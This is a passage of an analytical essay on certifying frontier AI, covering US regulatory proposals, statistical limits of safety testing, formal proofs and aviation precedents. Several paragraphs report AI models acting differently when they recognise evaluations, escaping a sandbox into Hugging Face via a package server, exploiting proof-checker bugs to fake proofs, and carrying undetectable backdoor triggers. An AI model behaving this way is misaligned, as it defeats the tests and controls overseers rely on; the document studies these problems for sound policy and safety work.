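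A safety case can also fail completely. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe. BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the Nimrod, and another company, QinetiQ, was the Ministry of Defence's independent adviser.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found in 2009 that the work had become a paper exercise. The people involved assumed that an aircraft with more than 30 years of service was safe, so they documented its safety instead of looking for dangers. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", but the ministry still accepted the work.

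Haddon-Cave found that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft. He recommended shorter documents, written with the people who operate the equipment, and suggested calling them "risk cases" so that authors would look for risks. Nancy Leveson, whose experiment with separately written programs came up earlier, argued more broadly in 2011 that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is. Defenders of safety cases reply that authors can be required to record every serious doubt and their answer to it, and that a good reviewer's job is to attack the argument.

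That reply is reasonable, but it relies heavily on the reviewer. The Nimrod had an independent adviser, and it didn't help. AI developers could also repeat the central mistake, since a company that had released 20 models without a catastrophe might well assume that the next was safe anyway. Whether safety cases would work for AI depends a good deal on who reads them, what that reader may see and what happens if they aren't convinced. The American proposals differ most on these points.

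### OpenAI's plan: a federal test without a veto

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) proposes both a test of the model and checks on the company. It would give most of the work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Department of Commerce that already tests some models by agreement with their developers.

Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would have to go through its evaluation before public release. It would examine what a model can do, how well the safeguards work, and how much risk remains in the system as the developer plans to deploy it. CAISI could recommend changes but not block the release. The developer would make the final decision and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response.

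The law would also set a deadline. If CAISI missed it for lack of people or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. A somewhat similar rule lets American drug companies start human trials 30 days after submitting their plans unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objects. But the FDA can stop a trial during those 30 days, whereas CAISI could only give advice.

A deadline prevents an understaffed office from holding up a model indefinitely. It also means that if Congress cut CAISI's budget, more models would reach the public without an evaluation, especially when several companies released models at once, as competitors often do.

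An independent auditor would also confirm each year that the developer had followed its own safety framework, and assessors certified by CAISI would periodically examine its security, its internal use of powerful models and its progress towards AI that improves itself. OpenAI is right that the government learns little about these matters from tests before release. Its plan also calls for enforceable penalties for breaking the transparency, reporting and safety rules, and would bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that had not had a recognised evaluation. But if CAISI found a model dangerous and the developer released it anyway, the main sanctions would be bad publicity and the threat of lawsuits.

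### From Hassabis's regulator to the Standards Authority

Six weeks later, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a different institution in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, meaning the industry pays for it and it sets and enforces rules for its members. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises it, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations.

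The AI version would have a board that included independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. Industry would provide most of the money, because a body that tests frontier models needs expensive computers and has to compete with AI companies for staff. The body would write the tests and run them with federal agencies and national laboratories. It would also classify models as frontier models by their benchmark scores instead of their training compute. A dangerous model would then not escape the rules because it needed little compute to train, but a developer might not know whether the rules applied until it had built and tested the model.

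At first, companies would share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States, wherever it was made and whether or not its weights were public. The body would revise the tests perhaps every quarter and eventually write its own secret tests, so developers couldn't train their models to do well on them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the danger became serious enough.

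The later stage of this plan fits the first position better than the third. Hassabis would encourage companies to vet their staff and protect their systems, but a model's access to the market would depend on its own test results. The plan is thus a kind of type certification carried out by a body that industry pays for. It also assumes that someone can set a sound pass mark, though Hassabis would sensibly make the tests compulsory only after they have worked for a while.

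The idea spread quickly. Fortune (2026) listed Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, among its supporters. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reported that Amodei, Hassabis and OpenAI's Sam Altman all wanted outsiders to test frontier models before their public release. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that Hassabis hoped to have the body working before the end of the year. By 17 July the White House was reviewing a proposal based on FINRA, according to a Bloomberg report that Nguyen and colleagues cite.

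The companies then went ahead without the government. On 15 September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the body would have no government oversight and might start by the end of the year or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), whose title gives the body's provisional name, reports that its tasks would include certifying outside auditors and writing rules on how companies test new models and report incidents. The companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order didn't win enough support within the administration.

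Losing that oversight changes the institution considerably. A stockbroker generally has to belong to FINRA to do business with the public, so expulsion can end a career, and the Securities and Exchange Commission must approve most of FINRA's rules. AI companies don't have to join the Standards Authority or stay in it, and its enforcement powers over members were still unsettled in September. The slowdown Hassabis described would also be riskier, because competitors who agree among themselves to hold back products may be breaking antitrust law. A voluntary body could still write useful standards, as SAE and RTCA do for aviation, but it would have no regulator like the FAA backing it.

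### The FRONTIER Act's licensed assessors

The most detailed plan for checking developers is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its lead sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred the bill to committee on 23 July. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

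Its central institution is the independent verification organisation, a private body that the government licenses to assess AI developers. The idea comes from "regulatory markets", which the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed for AI in April 2023. In their scheme, the government decides what results it wants and requires companies to buy regulatory services from a licensed private regulator. These regulators compete to find better and cheaper ways of achieving the results, and the government withdraws the licences of any that fail to achieve them.

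The scheme should work best where failures are frequent enough to count. A government could compare two private regulators of delivery robots by how many pedestrians the robots hit each year. For catastrophic risks, there may be no results to compare until a catastrophe has happened. Two regulators could both have perfect records even if one had approved models with ten times the risk.

The FRONTIER Act deals with this by having the government examine the methods of the assessors, who in turn examine the developers' methods. An assessor applying for a licence must submit a plan that covers its tests, its staff's qualifications, how it will get faults corrected, and how it will keep up with the technology. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security must find every part of the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence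 if, for instance, new technology makes the assessor's methods obsolete.

The bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its demands increase with the size of the developer.

| Developer's revenue and AI spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Any amount | Publish a report on each new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
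| Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Also publish and follow a safety framework, with a yearly outside audit of compliance |
| Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Also hire a licensed assessor to judge whether the company's safety method is adequate |

King supports the bill but points out that a company could spend far more than $10 billion on research without facing the strictest duties, because it had nothing to sell yet. He would apply those duties to a company that passed either threshold. He also objects that the Under Secretary may raise the computing threshold but not lower it, even though better algorithms could let developers build equally dangerous models with less computing.

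The developer would choose a licensed assessor and would have to give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems, including those used for models that only the company's employees can use. At least every six months, the assessor would send a report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer couldn't suppress a bad one. The developer would then have 14 days to explain how it will correct any faults. The assessor would have a week after that to give a signed opinion on whether the corrections are enough, and the opinion would have to reach the Under Secretary within 30 days of the original report. If the assessor later concluded that new information made a favourable finding wrong, it would have to report that within a week.

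The assessor judges safeguards adequate if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to an attack that kills 10,000 people, an expected toll of ten deaths. If hospitals are expected to save 100 lives with it, the model could pass, while an equally dangerous model used only for writing adverts might fail. Aircraft certification makes no such allowance for usefulness, so an air ambulance must meet the same limit as an airliner, one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

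Weighing benefits makes some sense, because refusing a very useful model also leads to deaths. But the biggest models have so many users that their benefits could outweigh almost any risk an assessor was likely to estimate. The definition also doesn't clearly require a developer to remove a danger that it could remove cheaply. British offshore law, by contrast, requires an operator to reduce its risks as far as is reasonably practicable, even if its oil is worth far more than the harm the operator might cause. The Under Secretary could partly fill this gap through the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which are due within 180 days under the bill.

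A bad opinion would have limited direct consequences. The section on assessments provides fines of up to $1 million a day for a developer that fails to hire an assessor, denies it access, misses a report or misleads the government. It sets no fine for a developer that answers every question honestly but then doesn't fix the problem. The Under Secretary must make rules on when corrective action is compulsory, and much would depend on how strict those rules were.

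The House bill has a stronger remedy for emergencies. An assessor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend a model's development, release or internal use, and the order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. As in Anthropic's draft bill, the harm must involve more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. However, the House bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, which suggests that the risk has to exist now but the attack doesn't have to be near. A model that could help someone begin a year's work on a virus might therefore qualify under the House bill, though perhaps not under Anthropic's draft.

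King expects competition to improve the assessors, because no developer wants to hire one that is slow, expensive or incompetent. But developers may also prefer a lenient assessor, as companies may when they choose their own auditors.

### ARI's plan: the government decides what is adequate

In August, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published its own plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, which uses the same two checks as the House bill but assigns them differently. Under the FRONTIER Act, a private assessor judges whether a large company's safety method is adequate. ARI would never let a private body make that judgment, which it regards as a public policy decision. Private verifiers could at most check whether a company had followed its framework.

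The plan would cover developers that have trained a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each developer would publish a framework covering five kinds of risk: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation, and models acting outside human control. For each risk, the framework would have to explain the tests, which results would make the company act, and when it would tell the government.

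A federal regulator would set minimum standards for these frameworks and raise them as safety research improved. It could change a technical requirement but could not lower the level of safety it achieved. If a company showed that a stronger measure was feasible, the regulator could require it of every company. These rules would stop companies from quietly weakening their promises, as they can now, but might also make a company reluctant to show that an expensive measure works.

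Government examiners would do all the checking at first, partly through a permanent team for the developers like those the Federal Reserve has for the largest banks. ARI doubts that a healthy market of private verifiers exists, and its plan would work without one. If one developed, private verifiers would come in gradually:

1. The government does all the examinations.
2. The government and one accredited verifier, chosen by the developer, both examine each kind of risk.
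3. Two accredited verifiers examine each kind of risk. The developer chooses one and the government assigns the other.

The government would still do some examinations in the third stage, so that its staff didn't lose the skill. Developers would pay the verifiers through a fund that the regulator runs.

ARI also differs from the House bill on when verifiers can be sued for their mistakes. The bill protects licensed assessors from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim proves wilful misconduct. ARI would offer some protection while the government was examining the same risks, and remove it once the public depended mainly on private verifiers. Immunity would make it easier to find companies willing to do the work, but would take away one reason to do it carefully.

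In an emergency, named senior officials could halt the development or use of a model, or order a company to recall one. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of severe harm. Developers would also have to state in their own frameworks when they would stop. If a developer and the regulator disagreed about whether a safeguard was good enough, work would halt until they settled it. OpenAI's plan has the opposite default and lets a developer go ahead if CAISI hasn't finished.

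How much delay this caution causes depends on the regulator. A two-week halt while experts repeated a test would be tolerable, but an eight-month halt because nobody was available to repeat it might not be. ARI itself expects the government could keep enough expertise, but probably not enough people to examine every developer continuously. Its plan therefore relies most heavily on an institution that the United States would largely have to build from scratch.

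### What Washington does now

While Congress considers these plans, federal officials already decide when some models may be released. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it is not intended to create a licence. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, described these events in October in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

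Axios reported in July that officials privately considered a completely hands-off approach untenable and were improvising because of fears about hacking. By August, ARI was writing that the administration regularly prevented releases on "unspecified criteria". In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. King is still right that no federal law requires anyone to oversee frontier models. Developers take part voluntarily, but each knows that the government has already forced a competitor to withdraw two models.

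This arrangement let officials act within days, whereas Congress has not passed any of the bills. Officials may also have had classified information about how foreign hackers would use the models. But export controls are meant to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals, and they include no test of whether a model is safe for the public. Without published criteria, a developer can't prepare for the review, and outsiders can't tell whether officials treat two companies alike. The decisions are also hard to learn from, because even if the government was right to block a model in June and to allow it in July, outsiders don't know what changed.

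The table compares current practice with the four plans and the proposed Standards Authority.

| | What the check covers | Who writes the criteria | Who judges | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The most capable models before release, and the company regularly | CAISI, and the company in its own framework | CAISI for models, and outside auditors and assessors for the company | Published advice and penalties for breaking the rules, but no veto |
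| Hassabis | Each frontier model | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | The same body, with federal agencies | Advice at first, later exclusion from the US market |
| Standards Authority | Testing, incident reports and auditors | The companies' own body | Not settled | Not settled |
| FRONTIER Act | The largest developers' safety methods | The Commerce Department sets minimums, and assessors propose methods | A licensed assessor that the developer chooses | Recommendations, fines for obstruction, and emergency suspension |
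| ARI | Developers' safety methods and models | A federal regulator | The government, perhaps with private help on compliance | Penalties, halts during disputes, and emergency orders |
| Current practice | Individual models | The government, which has published none | Federal officials | Requests and export-control orders |

### Certifying countries

All these plans are American, but a model approved in one country can cause harm in another. Hassabis would use the size of the American market to influence foreign developers, whose models would have to pass the American tests to be sold there. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes a new international organisation that would certify countries instead of models or companies. It would check whether each government's system for regulating AI met agreed minimum standards.

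Civil aviation already works partly this way. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, sets standards and audits how well each country's authorities enforce them, but doesn't certify airlines or aircraft itself. The FAA makes its own judgments of those authorities against the same standards. In 2021 it found that Mexico's aviation authority fell short, and until 2023 Mexican airlines could not add new flights to the United States. The restriction applied however safe an airline was, which gave the airlines a reason to press their government to improve.

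Trager and colleagues would put similar pressure on countries through trade. Members could ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries and refuse to sell those countries the specialised chips used to train models. Each country would choose how to meet the standards, so one might license private assessors while another used government examiners. The international inspectors would examine each country's regulator, so companies wouldn't have to show their secrets to a foreign body.

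Such a system can take decades to develop. Countries agreed to create the aviation organisation in 1944, but its compulsory safety audits began only in 1999. The threat is also easier to carry out with aircraft. A country can turn away an aeroplane at its border, but it would struggle to identify every product designed with the help of an uncertified model, or to keep out a file of weights. The chips are a better target, because few companies can make the most advanced ones.

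The plan would cover most of the frontier only if the United States and China both accepted audits. An American application would currently be difficult to assess, because the auditors would need to compare the government's decisions with its rules, and the government hasn't published any.

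## Whether safety can be measured well enough to certify

Whoever certifies AI needs evidence of how often a system fails. The most obvious evidence is a long run of tests without a failure, but a short calculation shows that such a run can prove surprisingly little about very safe systems.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails each trial independently with probability p. Its chance of passing one trial is 1 − p, and its chance of passing n in a row is (1 − p)^n. A tester who has seen n passes in a row can rule out any value of p that would have made such a run very unlikely. The usual cut-off is 5%, so the highest remaining value of p satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. When p is small, (1 − p)^n is almost the same as e^(−pn), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so the upper limit on p is about 3/n.

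After 3,000 trials without a failure, for example, the tester can be 95% confident that the system fails less than once in 1,000 trials. The table applies the rule to three more demanding claims. Kalra and Paddock calculated the figures for cars in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND.

| Claim | Testing needed, with no failures | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Less than one harmful answer per million requests | 3 million requests | 35 days at one request a second |
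| No more deaths per mile than human drivers cause in the United States (1.09 per 100 million miles) | 275 million miles | 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour |
| Less than one failure per billion hours, the limit for catastrophic failures in airliners | 3 billion hours | About 342,000 years for one unit |

A single failure during the test raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the tester needs over 50% more trials to establish the same limit. Measuring a rate is even harder than showing that it is low. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, because the testers would have to wait for roughly 96 deaths. The same 100 cars would need about 400 years to drive that far. Waymo's driverless cars had covered about 270 million miles by June 2026, but they did so in public service,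 after regulators had allowed them on the roads.

The claim about harmful answers looks by far the easiest to test, since a computer can send 3 million requests to a model, but the answers also have to be judged. A person who took a minute over each would need 50,000 hours, or nearly 30 years of full-time work. A program could judge them instead, but if it missed half of the harmful answers, the true limit would be two in a million rather than one. Even one in a million may be too high, because a service that answered a billion requests a day would give a thousand harmful answers daily.

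### How the assumptions fail

The 3/n rule assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble real use. If a tester writes 3,000 questions and rewords each one a thousand times, the 3 million results may provide little more evidence than 3,000 independent trials, which would support only a claim that the system fails less than about once in 1,000 uses. And if the questions come from a homework helper, the results don't show how often a triage tool would fail.

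An attacker breaks the second assumption on purpose. Suppose some odd phrasing always gets past a model's safeguards, but only one ordinary request in a billion uses it. A test of 3 million ordinary requests has a 0.3% chance of including it. The certificate would be accurate for ordinary users, but an attacker who found the phrasing would succeed every time and could publish it for others. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) recall that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months before release, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day. They add that someone could plant a hidden trigger in a model, and that testers would find the trigger practically impossible to detect unless they already knew it.

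Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, express this difference between attackers and defenders in the language of logic. One working attack proves a system unsafe, but no list of failed attacks proves it safe. They show that any fixed rule for when to stop looking for attacks will pass infinitely many unsafe programs, however good the program proposing the attacks is. The result covers all possible programs, so it doesn't show how often a sensible rule would be wrong about the ones people actually build. It does suggest that a certifier should trust a test that finds a danger much more than one that finds nothing.

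### Why software engineers gave up on measuring

Engineers were looking for ways around these numbers long before anyone wanted to certify a language model, and two papers examined the main ideas in 1993. Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, stated their conclusion in their title, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Littlewood and Strigini independently reached much the same conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*.

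One idea was to fix each bug as it appeared and extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from six programs. In one, the failure rate per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% over the first six bugs. If the trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs before the program was reliable enough for flight control. But the common bugs show up first, so finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

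Another idea was to test faster than real time. This works for a system that receives one input a day, because testers can run centuries of inputs in a year or so. A flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second and can't run much faster. Language models are better suited to this kind of testing because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. Looking back at their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. The remaining doubts are whether the simulator is realistic and whether each answer is judged correctly.

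A third idea was to let separately written versions of a program vote, although such versions tend to share some errors. Butler and Finelli consider three versions that each fail once in a million runs, with one run a second. The system fails about once in 100 million hours if the versions fail independently, but it could fail as often as once in 100 hours if they don't. To tell these cases apart, testers must wait for two versions to fail together, which may take longer than any test. In another of their examples, 100 years of testing would probably reveal no joint failures, even if these were a thousand times more common than independence implied. A developer who uses one language model to check another faces the same difficulty, and it may be worse if both models learned from similar text.

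Littlewood and Strigini also ask how much confidence a good development record justifies. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and there was no prior opinion about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A developer that has built 20 models, all apparently safe, could claim a 21 in 22 chance that the next one is safe. Even that assumes that the new model resembles the old ones and that all 20 were in fact safe.

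In 2025, a contributor to an engineers' mailing list objected, in a discussion called *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that calculations like Kalra and Paddock's ignore everything known about a car before its first test mile. Developers take many precautions when building a car, the contributor argued, so the test miles should add to earlier confidence. This criticism is fair and applies to AI as well, but the earlier confidence also needs a basis. Littlewood and Strigini give an example in which engineers want a system that will probably run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only a thousand. Almost all of the engineers' confidence has to come from what they believed before the test.

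They advise designing systems so that the software doesn't have to be as reliable. Under British nuclear power guidelines at the time, engineers were never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. By the 3/n rule, supporting that failure rate takes 30,000 demands without a failure, which is feasible. Separate safety equipment has to provide the remaining reliability. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini stressed that they had never proposed one numerical limit for all software. A few lines of code in a reactor's shutdown system can support a stronger reliability claim than an air traffic control network can.

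### A statistical certificate for neural networks

Some researchers think AI needs a measured failure rate anyway. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, argue that no major AI law sets an acceptable level of risk or a way to check that a system stays below that level. They propose a certificate that provides both.

A public authority first sets two inputs. One, called δ (delta), is the highest acceptable probability of failure. The other, ε (epsilon), is the range of disturbances the system must tolerate, such as glare or sensor noise. Levy and Perl compare choosing δ to setting a speed limit, which also accepts some deaths in exchange for mobility. The developer then tests the system. For an emergency braking system that has to recognise pedestrians, the test would go as follows:

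1. Draw a random sample of photographs in which the network correctly sees a pedestrian.
2. Make many randomly disturbed copies of each photograph, staying within ε.
3. Record, for each copy, how confident the network is in its most likely wrong answer.
4. Check whether these scores follow a bell curve, rescaling them if necessary, and use the curve to calculate how often the wrong answer would win.
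5. Average the results over all the photographs and add a margin for sampling error, using a formula called Hoeffding's inequality.

The system passes if the final figure is no higher than δ. An outside body can repeat the test without seeing the network's weights, and the authority has to state publicly how much failure it will accept. Both are advantages over the EU's self-assessments.

However, the guarantee doesn't cover attackers or any conditions outside ε. The test also starts from photographs that the network already gets right and measures whether its answers stay correct when the photographs are disturbed. A network that missed one pedestrian in 100 in perfectly clear pictures could therefore still get an excellent score.

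The experimental support comes from earlier papers. On small collision-avoidance networks of about 300 neurons, the method's estimates were within 1% of an exact calculation and took less than 16 minutes, while the exact calculation took hours. Researchers also tried the method on a language model, replacing single characters to imitate typing errors. The estimates were off by at most 0.17 percentage points, but the scores often failed the test for a bell curve, so the formal guarantee didn't hold. Levy and Perl describe the procedure for the braking system but report no measurements.

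They nevertheless set δ for the braking system at one failure in a billion hours. An error of 0.17 percentage points is more than a million times larger than that. The sampling margin is a bigger obstacle. At the 99% confidence they discuss, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 2.3 billion billion photographs, even if the network never fails. No developer will ever have that many, so the braking system couldn't pass however good it was. The exact version of the 3/n calculation would need 4.6 billion. Both calculations also limit failures per photograph, while the target is per hour, and a camera that analyses ten pictures a second analyses 36,000 in an hour.

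Levy and Perl admit that the inequality is very conservative, and a developer could substitute a tighter one. The certificate would then depend mostly on the assumption that the scores follow a bell curve. A probability of one in a billion corresponds to a score about six standard deviations from the average, but testing 10,000 disturbed copies shows the curve's shape only out to about four. Beyond that the curve is extrapolated, and a rare and dangerous weakness would lie in that region.

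Levy and Perl present the certificate as aviation's approach applied to AI. But aviation doesn't measure software against the one-in-a-billion limit, because the DO-178C guideline sets standards for careful development instead of a failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini quote earlier versions of the guideline, which explain that its writers looked at ways of estimating the probability of remaining software errors and found none reliable enough. Aviation is therefore a precedent for certifying software without the number that Levy and Perl want on the certificate.

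This doesn't show that aviation's approach is right. Littlewood and Strigini thought it odd to require a very low failure rate and then accept other, insufficient evidence because nobody can demonstrate that rate. They were unhappy when engineers later cited their work to defend the practice. Levy and Perl's certificate might be useful for more modest targets. If a warning system could tolerate one miss in 1,000, developers could test it properly, though they could also just show it 3,000 realistic scenes and count the misses.

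### What a mathematical proof covers

A proof can cover every possible input at once. The usual method, Kang and Kim explain, is to find a property that is true when a program starts, stays true after every step, and rules out the harm.

Suppose the language model in the invoice agent from the first section can't pay anyone directly. It has to send each request to a small conventional program, which releases a payment only if the day's total stays below $10,000. The total starts at zero every morning and no payment can take it over the limit, so the agent will never pay out more than $10,000 in a day, whatever the model outputs. Nobody has to understand or test the model to know this.

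Dalrymple and colleagues want to give AI systems guarantees of this kind, which they call "guaranteed safe AI". Each guarantee needs a specification that defines acceptable behaviour mathematically, a world model that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a verifier that produces a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of harm, that others can check. In the example, the specification is the daily limit, and the world model includes an assumption that the small program is the only route to the company's money.

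Both can fail even if the proof contains no errors. If the agent receives a forged invoice for $9,000, it may pay it, because the specification doesn't mention forgery. If the agent finds the bank password in an old email and logs in to the bank's website, the limit no longer applies. Something like this happened when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. They escaped through a server that was meant only to supply software packages, but they could also make it send requests elsewhere. Kang and Kim point out that a proof based on the testers' understanding of that server would have been valid, but the models would still have escaped.

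Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models and specifications by how much safety they would provide. The lowest-ranked options are having no world model or using an opaque simulator learned from data. Higher-ranked world models include causal models that experts have fully checked and models derived from the laws of physics. Specifications range from none to a complete account of everything people want. The payment limit would rank somewhere in the middle because it is a handwritten rule for one narrow property. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is far harder to write, because it needs a definition of harm and a prediction of what the person will do with the advice.

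Critics object that the world is too complicated to model this well. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and that a model at least makes them explicit. A model can also allow for uncertainty, for instance by assuming that a person might do any of several things and requiring the system to be safe in every case. This is a good reply, but the uncertainty can greatly weaken the guarantee. They give a formula for a model that may be wrong at each step. If the chance of error is 1 in 10,000 per step, a proof about 10,000 steps guarantees only a 37% probability of safety. Somebody also has to estimate that chance of error, which brings back the problem of measuring rare failures.

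The proof checker itself may have faults. Kang and Kim report that the developers of Lean, a widely used program for checking mathematical proofs, fixed several bugs in 2026 that could have let it accept false statements. AI systems helped find the bugs, and an OpenAI agent used one of them to write two working "proofs" of a falsehood. Faults in a checker are easier to deal with than a bad world model, because a second checker can examine the same proof. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property of real software turned out to be false. Such a record would help certifiers decide how much weight to give a proof.

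Finding proofs used to be one of the main obstacles, but AI has made it easier, as Dalrymple and colleagues expected. In October 2026 OpenAI published more than 700 mathematical manuscripts from an internal model, many with proofs that Lean can check. This makes the specification and the world model relatively more important, because even a machine that can prove almost anything provable must be given a statement to prove.

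Certification also has theoretical limits. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that any fixed formal system will fail to certify some safe behaviours once their shortest possible description exceeds a certain length. A certifier could work within this limit by approving only systems designed to be provably safe, but no current frontier model would qualify. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how such models behave. It describes proofs about the code that AI writes, and about the software that contains the AI, as more promising. A certifier could require a proof for the program that limits the invoice agent's payments and rely on other evidence for the agent itself.

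### What tests of AI models leave out

For the models themselves, that other evidence is mostly tests, and recent results show that a single score can leave out how consistently a model answers. *EarthRecord* (2026), a test of how well AI agents interpret satellite images, includes 226 questions that each model attempted three times. Claude Opus 5.5 was right in 89% of its attempts and got 85% of the questions right all three times. GPT-6 Luna's figures were 40% and 19%. It was right once or twice out of three on 100 of the questions, so a single attempt would have been a poor guide to its next answer. Even a perfect score on 226 questions would show only that the error rate on similar questions was below about 1 in 75.

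Safety tests can be unstable too. Levy and Perl cite research in which changing a prompt's formatting, but not its meaning, made leading language models switch between refusing and obeying harmful requests in 5% to 20% of cases. A certifier who tested only one format could pass or fail the same model by luck.

Repeating a test doesn't help if the model can tell that it is being tested. Dalrymple and colleagues raised this possibility in 2024, and there is now some evidence for it. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI found that models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of being evaluated. A test would make such a model look safer than it is. A test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In Anthropic's reruns of its 2026 hacking incident, two newer models did harm only after stating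 that the exercise was a simulation, so they might have behaved better with a real target.

This problem has arisen before in product certification. In 2015 US regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise the official emissions test. The cars passed in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road. Independent researchers exposed this by measuring the cars' exhaust in ordinary driving. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software deliberately, but a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

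AI testers can do something similar by replaying requests from real users, which makes a test harder to recognise and brings it closer to the assumptions behind the 3/n rule. This works when the AI only answers questions. But testers can't let an agent empty a real bank account to see whether it would, so at some point they have to simulate its environment, and a capable agent may notice.

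## Whether approval can keep up with changing systems

Even a perfect test covers only the version tested. AI developers replace their models every few months, and their customers change the surrounding software even more often. Aircraft also change, but more slowly, and aviation has detailed rules on when a change needs new approval.

### How aviation approves a change

*Changes to Type Certificates*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, classifies a change to an aircraft's design as minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability or anything else that affects airworthiness. A manufacturer can get minor changes approved, by a method agreed with the FAA, before submitting any data. All other changes are major, and the manufacturer must show that the change and the areas it affects meet the requirements.

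Companies other than the manufacturer can also change an aircraft. A firm that converts old passenger jets into freighters, for example, applies for a supplemental type certificate, which covers the conversion and its effects on the original design. A company that retrains someone else's AI model is in a similar position. If a change is so extensive that almost the whole design must be investigated again, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes requiring a new type certificate* requires the applicant to apply for a new certificate.

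Deciding which requirements a changed aircraft must meet is harder. By default, it must meet those in force on the date of the application for the change. According to the FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013), the agency adopted this rule in 2000 because small changes had accumulated until some aircraft differed greatly from the originals. But the exceptions are broad. The manufacturer can use older requirements when the change is not "significant", when they cover an area the change doesn't affect, or when meeting the newer ones would be impractical or add little to safety. A change is automatically significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original certificate no longer hold.

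The FAA certified the first Boeing 737 in 1967, and the 737 MAX is still legally a change to that design. The FAA excused the MAX from parts of a 2010 requirement on how warnings reach the crew, after Boeing argued that full compliance would be impractical. The arguments for such exceptions are that pilots can move between similar cockpits, the old parts have a long service record, and a manufacturer that had to redesign everything might keep selling the older model.

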